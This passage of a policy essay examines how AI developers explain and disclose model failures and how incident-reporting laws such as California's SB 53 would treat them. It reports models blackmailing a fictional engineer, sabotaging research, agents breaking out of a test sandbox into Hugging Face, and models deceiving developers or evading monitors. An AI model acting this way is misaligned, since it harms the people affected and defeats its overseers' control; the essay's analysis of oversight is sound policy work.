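Several experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the story called the AI Claude than when it used another name, as one would expect if safety training had tied good conduct to a particular character. Adding tool descriptions to the safety exercises led to a small but significant improvement, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Further training on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs lowered one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

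Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success does not prove what caused it. The case against the other two hypotheses is even weaker. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning was probably not the cause of the problem, because more of it made their models behave better. But that experiment used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about training for coding or other abilities. They worked mainly with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, while the best-known blackmail result came from Claude Opus 4. They also concede that they cannot fully explain several of their findings.

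Anthropic has also given the public a simpler explanation. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company said that the behaviour came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This attributes the behaviour to other people's writing, whereas the technical account attributes it largely to a gap in Anthropic's own training. Both explanations can be true, but someone who read only the simpler one would not learn which part the company was able to fix.

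Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude itself without its base models and training data. But models from several companies blackmailed people in the same test, which suggests a common cause. Internet text and the common industry practice of training assistants mostly through chat are both obvious candidates. Of the three companies' explanations, Anthropic's has the most experimental support. xAI's, which blames a few English sentences in its prompts, would be the easiest to test if the company kept a complete record of those prompts.

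### Who should see what

The three explanations would be useful to different people. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice in April 2025 needed to know immediately that the new version flattered its users, but could not have used a description of reward signals. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to list known limitations with later updates. The table shows what each audience needs to know about the layers of a model's making, and how some members of that audience could use the information against the interests of others.

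| Audience | What it needs | What it could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Prompt notice in plain words that behaviour has changed, and the standing instructions on contested subjects | The exact wording of safeguards, to talk the model out of them |
| Business customers | Which instructions and permissions are risky, and warning before the model version changes | Details of the safeguards, to remove those that get in the way of a product |
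| Affected third parties | Whether an AI system handled their messages or decided something about them, who ran it and how to complain | Transcripts, to obtain other people's private messages |
| Researchers | Prompts, tools, earlier model versions, and enough about training to test a causal claim | Reproducible attacks, if they publish before a fix exists |
| Other developers | The cause of the failure and the remedy that worked | Training methods, to copy a rival, and test scenarios, to train for a good score |
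| Regulators | The whole account, including trade secrets, with the evidence behind it | Knowledge of how instructions shape opinions, to press for political changes |

Affected third parties are in the weakest position, because they often have no account with the developer and receive no release notes. People did not have to use Grok for it to insult them on X. Those it insulted would have learned why from a published system prompt, but a named person who could take the posts down would have been more useful to them.

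### The costs of openness

Developers object that they compete on data sources and training methods. If a company spends years finding a good mixture of data and then publishes it, rivals can use it without doing the same work. The objection is strongest for training data and rewards, and much weaker for system prompts. Anthropic has published system prompts going back to 2024, and an xAI engineer once said his company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. Kutasov and colleagues even described, step by step, how they produced their best safety training data, and hoped that other laboratories would use similar techniques. A company can sometimes share a method that prevents harm while keeping secret the methods that make its product more capable, although the two are hard to separate because one training process serves both purposes.

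Redaction is the usual compromise. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of AI companies by university researchers, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask only for a model's five largest sources of each kind of data. They also generally give credit to a company that explains that a contract forbids disclosure, which at least tells readers what information is missing. But the company decides what to redact, and readers cannot tell whether it is hiding something valuable or something embarrassing.

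Disclosure may also weaken security, because a precise description of a filter helps people evade it and a transcript of a successful attack can serve as a manual. The risk depends on the detail disclosed. Kutasov and colleagues printed an instruction that makes models misbehave more, which begins by telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Anyone could have written that sentence, so publishing it added almost no risk. For dangerous details, developers can grant access in tiers: the public gets a summary, researchers get prompts and model access under an agreement, and a regulator can demand the rest. However, the developer may choose friendly researchers, and the public must then trust people it did not choose.

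Published tests can also lose their value because later models may be trained on the scenarios, which may have happened with the blackmail test. Publicity can affect a model even without new training. For example, Grok 4 searched for its surname and found reports of its earlier outburst.

A developer can protect a test by publishing the result at once and holding back the exact scenario until it has written a replacement, or by publishing one set of scenarios and keeping a similar set private. Outsiders cannot repeat the test while its scenario is withheld, so a trusted group should have it from the start. Delay is much less suitable for warnings. If OpenAI had waited a few months to tell people about its model's flattery, the delay would not have protected any test, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

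### What developers disclose today

The December 2025 edition of the Index is the most detailed measurement of these practices. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models as of May 2025. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then reply, and their replies raised the average score by almost ten points.

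The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM's market position differs from that of a laboratory racing to build the most capable model.

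Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, scoring an average of 9.2 points out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points in this part, which covers training data and training objectives. Two of the explanations of bad behaviour from these companies, compared earlier in this section, concern training data or objectives, so outsiders have almost no independent information for checking them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests, so readers cannot judge whether a model scored well because it had trained on the test questions.

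The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as a year of declining transparency, apparently based on these scores. The size of the fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers made several indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. Companies that withdrew information are clearer evidence of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Participation also fell, with Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reporting that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before. Anthropic and xAI were among those that did not, which probably lowered their scores somewhat, since companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

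A total score is also only a rough guide to whether a developer has explained its model's conduct, because disclosing water consumption earns as much credit as disclosing the system prompt. By a count of the list, only 27 of the 100 indicators concern data, training methods or the policy for the model's behaviour. A company earns the point for the system prompt by publishing the default version for one product. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products, but xAI also publishes prompts on GitHub.

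Wan and colleagues suggest that the large developers want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies disclose least, including training data, and they ask whether governments should step in.

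## The case for making reports compulsory, and the case against

The fullest official argument for a legal duty to report comes from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three scholars for advice on governing advanced AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, three months before he signed a less strict bill, SB 53. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It accepts that developers know their own technology best, and wants outsiders to be able to check what developers say about it. It endorses no particular bill, but it favours "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for a system that would require developers to report harmful events and allow users to do so.

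The case for a mandate is that voluntary reporting yields too little information. Developers know of failures that nobody else can see and that matter to people outside the company. But a company that reports alone bears the burden, while its rivals share the benefit.

### What developers know

Bommasani and colleagues cite the histories of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies publicly stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

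AI developers' information advantage over outsiders is in one way greater than that of tobacco companies, because outside researchers could study smokers. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models was unreleased, so hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have examined it beforehand. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between what companies and governments know to widen as developers use their best models internally before releasing them.

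Developers are better placed than anyone to know about their models' failures, but often they don't. In the same case, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Developers also overlook failures in their own records. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure", meaning offences that never enter the statistics, and notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. A duty to report would therefore achieve little unless developers also had some duty to look for failures.

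### Who is harmed, and who pays for candour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which harms from AI fall on third parties, or are too diffuse, delayed or hard to trace for the company to bear their cost. Paying customers could respond to a failure by taking their business elsewhere, but third parties have no business to withdraw. Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test, and a person whose face appears in fake intimate images has usually bought nothing from the company that made the image generator. The market-failure premise holds for serious failures, but it does not justify compulsory reports of minor errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

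The drawbacks of disclosure fall mainly on the company that discloses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may withhold the results of stress tests that point to weak safeguards. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than uncooperative ones, as Anthropic found after it published the blackmail test. Meanwhile, other developers can learn from the failure without experiencing it themselves, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists among the benefits of sharing incidents. The reporting company does get some help in return. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts, including employees of rival companies, analysed the public facts for free.

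Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should be able to recognise a bad company by its silence. Suppose companies' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that a silent company is average, at 50. Every company below 50 gains by publishing its score. Buyers then infer that the silent ones average 75, so companies below 75 publish too, and so on until only the riskiest company stays silent.

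*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains why this unravelling stops. Buyers cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or has not tested its product. If half the companies in the example have not tested, their average risk of 50 lowers the average for the silent group. Tested companies with risk scores above about 59 then do best to say nothing, so about two in five of those with results keep them secret. Readers of a system card with no blackmail result face the same uncertainty, since the developer may have found no blackmail, found some or never tested for it.

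Companies sometimes report incidents without a clear legal duty. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic told the US government that a model being tested had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although the federal practices published later that month were voluntary.

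Voluntary reporting reveals some incidents, but nobody can count those that remain secret. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies can choose to reveal whatever reflects well on them. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, the public learned of that year's incidents only from independent researchers, the companies, their victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, so this is evidence against those laws as well as against voluntary reporting.

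### One developer's decision

Imagine a developer that has found a serious failure nobody outside knows about. Let B be the cost of the bad publicity from a report, and H the value of the outside help that a report would bring. Let F be the fine for concealment, and p the chance that the authorities discover it. A company that cares only about money reports if

B < H + pF

SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in bad publicity, mostly through lost contracts, but bring outside help worth $2 million, and that an unreported incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. The benefit of reporting, counting both the help and the expected fine avoided, is then $2 million + 0.1 × $1 million = $2.1 million. This is far below $20 million, so the company keeps quiet. With the other numbers unchanged,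 the fine would have to exceed $180 million for reporting to pay.

A daily fine could reach that level. If each day without a report were a separate violation, a $1 million fine would grow to $180 million in about six months. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, counts each day as a separate violation. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes those penalties as part of the bill's emergency powers to suspend a model, not as fines for late reports.

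The formula also leaves out the scandal of a cover-up. Suppose that exposure would cost the company $40 million in bad publicity on top of the fine, twice the cost of an honest report. Reporting then saves the company money if the chance of discovery is above 18/41, or about 44%, with a $1 million fine, and above 18/40, or 45%, with no fine. The fine therefore hardly affects this company's decision, but whistleblowers, audits and well-preserved records could reverse it by making discovery more likely.

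| Situation | Cost of reporting | Help plus expected cost of concealment | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20m | $2.1m | No |
| Discovery is certain, no extra scandal | $20m | $3m | No |
| Fine of $200m, 10% chance of discovery | $20m | $22m | Yes |
| Cover-up scandal of $40m, 10% chance | $20m | $6.1m | No |
| Cover-up scandal of $40m, 50% chance | $20m | $22.5m | Yes |
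| Confidential report, publicity cost cut to $2m | $2m | $2.1m | Barely |

The last row shows that confidentiality can make reporting in a company's interest without a larger fine, but users and affected third parties may then learn nothing. A mandate that covers every developer could also reduce the harm a company suffers from publicity, because no company would stand out merely for reporting.

If a failure would cause only $1 million of bad publicity, the company would report it even without a law, because the outside help is worth more than that. A weakly enforced duty will therefore tend to bring in reports of the failures that companies least mind admitting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, and expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want to find a risk.

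The model is too pessimistic about compliance. Many companies obey laws even when they have little to lose by breaking them, and a legal duty gives an employee who wants to report a stronger argument against a colleague who would rather wait. But the model also assumes that the company knows the event is reportable, which is too optimistic. Vague definitions give a reluctant company an excuse not to report and make concealment harder to prove.

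### The incentive not to test

The most serious objection to compulsory disclosure is that it cannot make a company publish a bad test result the company does not have. Polinsky and Shavell formalise this objection in a model where a company can pay to learn how risky its product is, and earns more when buyers believe the product is safe.

Suppose a company is considering a test that costs $3 million and is equally likely to go well or badly. Publishing a good result raises profits by $10 million, and publishing a bad one lowers them by $8 million. If the company must publish either way, the test is worth 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $8 million = $1 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. If the company may hide a bad result, and buyers do not penalise it for publishing nothing, the test is worth 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million on average, and the company runs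 it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more. In an earlier model by Matthews and Postlewaite, *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), a seller tests and discloses unless disclosure is mandatory, an effect they called paradoxical. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favourable to a mandate. It finds that voluntary disclosure can lead to too much spending on information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

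These results apply only loosely to AI. Polinsky and Shavell's model covers harm to buyers, who can pay less for a risky product, whereas many AI failures harm people who never bought the product. Developers also test their AI models to fix them, and would keep doing so if they had to publish the results. A duty to publish is most likely to discourage tests that mainly produce embarrassing findings, such as the blackmail test.

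One reply is to make testing compulsory too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that the problem would disappear if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. They cite a US rule that requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Even a narrow duty to test sets a minimum, though, and some developers accept the principle. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would require the largest developers to test for serious risks and report major incidents, with regular reviews by outside evaluators.

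Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule specifies what the assessment must contain, the company benefits from doing a superficial one or none. They propose minimum requirements for assessments, along with periodic reports that do not depend on a model's release date. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company is singled out for finding a problem.

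If disclosure stayed voluntary, companies would still have an incentive to remain ignorant of the dangers their systems pose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points out that companies already have reason to avoid writing down dangers, because courts can obtain internal documents and use them against the company. The paper proposes requiring companies to document these dangers.

AI also creates a version of the problem that bicycles do not. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes from test environments could train a model not to attempt them, or end up with one that attempts them only when nobody is watching. Either result would reduce the number of reports. It still favours mandatory reporting, partly because current models are bad at hiding their misbehaviour and later ones may hide it well.

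### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that spares a company some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Under the usual terms, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Safe-harbour proposals differ in what they offer.

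- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses.
- IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from a think tank, proposes a kind of bond. Developers pay in advance and recover the money in stages as they take part in good faith.
- GovAI recommends a pilot scheme first, which seems wise given how little experience there is with AI reports.

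A reporting mandate can come with a safe harbour for the people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European Union's aviation rules, which combine compulsory reports with non-punitive treatment.

Under the model of the developer's decision, a safe harbour might do little to encourage reporting. Immunity from a $1 million fine is worth at most $1 million, which is small to a company that fears losing $20 million in contracts. Protection from lawsuits would be worth much more, but its effect on victims depends on how broad it is. They could still sue over the harm if the rule only kept the report out of evidence, but would have to bear the loss themselves if it removed liability for the harm. IAPS proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, which is closer to the narrower rule.

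### Volume, paperwork and small developers

Regulators who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and widening it later, because overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". They also concede that reviewing reports costs money. They note that the US government's planned system of compulsory cyber-incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, but they think the benefits are probably far greater.

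Narrow criteria also have a drawback, since they can exclude important incidents. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena would accept a wider range of events as long as each report stays short, and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would limit reporting to national security. Before release, a developer would write a structured argument that its model does not threaten national security, and afterwards it would have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This catches warning signs before anyone is hurt, but a developer could reduce what it has to report by claiming less in its argument.

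Reports can also become a routine that informs nobody. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supports SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but objects that large developers must file quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It warns that these could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyses them. Bommasani and colleagues reply that sharing such information costs little because companies already produce much of it for themselves. That addresses the expense, but not the concern that nobody may read the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports can contain too little information, since existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

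The burden on small developers is the easiest objection to meet, because legislators can exempt them. SB 53 applies only above a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Neither computing power nor revenue tracks danger exactly. Reason Foundation notes that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a threshold model's ability four years later with an eighth of the computing power, and would fall outside the law. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has no products. The FRONTIER bill avoids this by applying its basic reporting duties to anyone who crosses the computing threshold, whatever their income.

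### Disclosure in place of safety rules

Some critics think disclosure laws require too little. ARI, a US advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The law requires developers to keep their published safety commitments, but it provides no systematic way to check that they do and sets no minimum for what they must promise. A company could truthfully publish that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. If it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

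Reason Foundation values the law for much the same restraint. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a legislature that wrote technical rules now would be guessing, while reports can provide evidence for better rules later. The two groups disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to wait. Gathering evidence first is reasonable if early failures are small and correctable, but not if one of the first serious failures could kill many people. Even if legislators wait for evidence before writing technical rules, a regulator who learns of an imminent danger needs some power to act on it, which a duty to report does not provide.

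Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the worry about substitution. They discuss "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness without any change in conduct, and write that "transparency alone is insufficient". They propose independent verification and a definite plan for using the information. So far, disclosure has not stopped California from considering measures beyond it. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on November 18, 2026 the state recommended legislation with safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

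Substitution is a greater danger in federal law. Both the FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Both also include audits or outside evaluation and a way to halt a dangerous model, but if Congress dropped those powers during negotiations and kept the override, a weak national duty to report could displace stronger state ones. ARI adds that Congress can take years to update a law even when everyone agrees on the change. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026, Tam noted that none of the federal proposals had yet become law.

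## Which events count as reportable incidents

A legal duty to report requires a definition of the event that triggers it. Legislators, international bodies and archivists have written definitions for different purposes, and an event that counts under one may not count under the others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that some require actual harm, while others also cover harm that nearly happened. Most of those written for policymakers require actual harm.

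### How the definitions differ

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm must actually occur, but it can be of any size. These rights include intellectual property, so an AI-written song that infringes a copyright could count.

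The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" lists similar harms but sets a higher threshold. Harm to health must be serious or fatal, and harm to property or the environment must be serious. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repaired the next day might not qualify. The rights category has no severity requirement and covers any infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, so it is the most likely ground for reporting a case of coercion that injured nobody.

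The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Including allegations suits an archive whose editors learn of events from the news and cannot wait for proof. Another archive, AIAAIC, counts only events that become public. A law could not use that condition, because companies would then have no duty to report incidents they kept secret.

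US federal agencies issued voluntary guidance in October 2026. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance excludes behaviour that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. It also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

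A break-out that damages nothing is a full incident under the federal definition, but at most a near miss under a definition based on harm. Under the federal definition, a near miss would come one step earlier, perhaps when an agent finds a way out and an engineer closes it in time. The federal definition is easier to apply because it is usually possible to tell from logs whether an agent crossed a boundary, whereas deciding that something could have caused harm requires guessing about events that never happened. The word "significant" still leaves room for argument.

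California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act originally tied its definition to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with essentially the same definition. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

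| Definition | Must harm occur? | How severe? | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | No minimum | No |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | No minimum | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, or a breach of rights obligations | Mostly death or serious harm | No |
| Federal guidance, "control incident" | No | Significant breach of the operator's controls | Defined separately |
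| SB 53, kind 1: interference with or theft of model weights | Yes | One death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, kind 2: a catastrophic risk comes about | Yes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No |
| SB 53, kind 3: loss of control of a model | Yes | One death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, kind 4: a model deceives its developer | No | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Some do |

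The severity given for kind 2 follows the most natural reading of the act, which requires harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk and defines that risk by these numbers. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, theft or extortion.

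The blackmail in Anthropic's test, a threat to expose one engineer's affair, falls far below SB 53's threshold for extortion. The law covers blackmail as a form of extortion, but only if it contributes to dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion-dollar loss, in a single incident.

Kind 3 has a much lower threshold, since one injured person is enough. It is hard to apply because the act does not define "loss of control". If a model that runs laboratory equipment ignores a stop command and burns a technician, the developer has probably lost control of it. If the model misreads the command and causes the same burn, the developer could call it an ordinary malfunction and report nothing.

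### The clause on deceiving the developer

Kind 4 is the only kind that requires no harm, and it is the closest to the behaviour in the blackmail tests. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

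**Deception of the developer.** The act requires the model to deceive its developer, and deceiving anyone else is not enough. Blackmail usually fails this condition because a threat works only if the victim understands it. Claude Opus 4 told the fictional engineer what it would do, and the engineer worked for an invented customer rather than the developer. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which misled the police but did not necessarily subvert Anthropic's monitoring. The sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues used fits the clause better, and a model that secretly damaged its own developer's research in real use might well meet the condition.

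The act excludes a model's deception of its developer if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". The exclusion applies only to kind 4, so kind 3 could still apply if a model injured somebody during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI had been running. But a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a model that falsified its logs during one would not obviously be exempt.

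The exclusion depends on what the testers intended, not on what the model thought was happening. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 stated in about a fifth of runs that its situation was real, but all its behaviour there was still elicited. If a model in ordinary use wrote that it was probably being tested and then disabled a monitor, its developer could not claim the exclusion, because nobody had designed a test.

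One good reason to exclude elicited behaviour is that a single experiment can produce hundreds of failures. In the main version of Anthropic's blackmail study, the seven Anthropic models tested resorted to blackmail in 474 of 700 runs. If every elicited failure were reportable, the state would have received 474 reports from that experiment and learned little more from the last than from the first. Developers would also have another reason not to run such tests.

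But a test may give the earliest warning of a dangerous tendency, and the exclusion keeps that warning out of the incident system. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments and to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A developer could reasonably leave the blackmail of one engineer out of both, since it doesn't meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

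The developer's own documents will usually be the best evidence of what a test was for, so a developer could describe the purpose broadly after something has gone wrong. Recording the purpose of every test before it starts would make this harder, but SB 53 does not require that.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The act gives no baseline or unit for measuring the increase. Suppose a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million before it discovered the deception, and at one in 100,000 afterwards. It could describe the change as a tenfold increase or as a rise of less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Developers can seldom estimate such chances, so the judgement will depend on what they think the deception reveals. For example, a falsified log might show that a model can defeat the monitoring its other safeguards rely on, or it might be a crude shortcut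 to a better test score.

The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets each of these conditions. Its report must explain why the event qualifies, but if it decides that an event does not qualify, it files nothing and the state never sees its reasoning. Large developers also set their own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, and they can judge an increase in risk by those thresholds. Members of the public may report incidents too, so the victim of a break-in could argue that it qualifies. The California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must review those from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

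### Five events under the same definitions

The table applies the definitions to five events. Most answers are interpretations of the wording, because regulators have published few decisions on such cases.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model blackmails a fictional engineer in a test | No | Not by its wording | No | No | Probably not |
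| A model makes the same threat to a real employee during internal use | Probably | Yes | Possibly, through fundamental rights | Probably not | Probably |
| An agent under test enters a real company's systems | If harm follows | Yes | Disputed | Not in the Hugging Face case, according to California | Yes |
| Somebody steals model weights and nobody is injured | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, on the Commission's non-binding view | No | Only if the model itself did it |
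| One fault causes a thousand small harms | Yes, as a series of events | Yes | Only if one harm is serious enough | Only if one event qualifies | Depends on each event |

The fictional engineer is the simplest case, although the AI Incident Database's entry on the test is hard to square with its own definition.

The most troubling result is SB 53's treatment of a model that blackmails a real employee. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to manage its email, and the model threatens to expose an engineer's affair unless he cancels its replacement. A person who did this could go to prison. Under SB 53 the developer probably has nothing to report, because the threat caused no bodily injury, fell far below the catastrophic scale and was made openly. The developer might have to report it if the model had also hidden its messages from the company's monitors. The act applies to internal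 use, and its reporting form includes a question about it, so the obstacle is the severity of the harm rather than where it happened. In Europe, a lawyer could argue that the model's use of private messages infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only once the theft results in death or bodily injury. That is late for a warning, because thieves can copy a model in hours and use it for years. An exception may apply if the model copies itself out of the developer's control. The act's definition of property includes intangible property, so if the weights were worth more than a billion dollars, the developer might have suffered a loss large enough to count as catastrophic. The developer could argue that it lost nothing because it still had the original.

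Reporting rules can miss a fault that causes many smaller losses. If one fault in a model cost each of 1,000 businesses $1.5 million, the total of $1.5 billion would exceed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. But the damage has to arise from "a single incident", and a developer could argue that there had been 1,000. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither SB 53 nor the EU regime has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually below the threshold. The OECD's definition avoids this problem by including a "series of events", but it imposes no duty on anyone.

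Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as one of the field's open problems. Counts can differ widely even for one event. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent system, yet everybody refers to a single breach. The same article reports California's allegation, which no court has tested, that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Such totals are hard to compare between companies unless every company groups events the same way. A sensible rule would be one report for each fault, with a running count of its occurrences and the total harm. SB 53 already allows developers to amend a report, though it does not require them to.

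### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

The first prominent test of SB 53's definition came within eight months of the law taking effect. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local) describes an August 10 legislative hearing about the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

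That is a fair description of the law, but it omits what was unusual about the case. The AI company's models attacked another company, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the AI company's own systems are the target.

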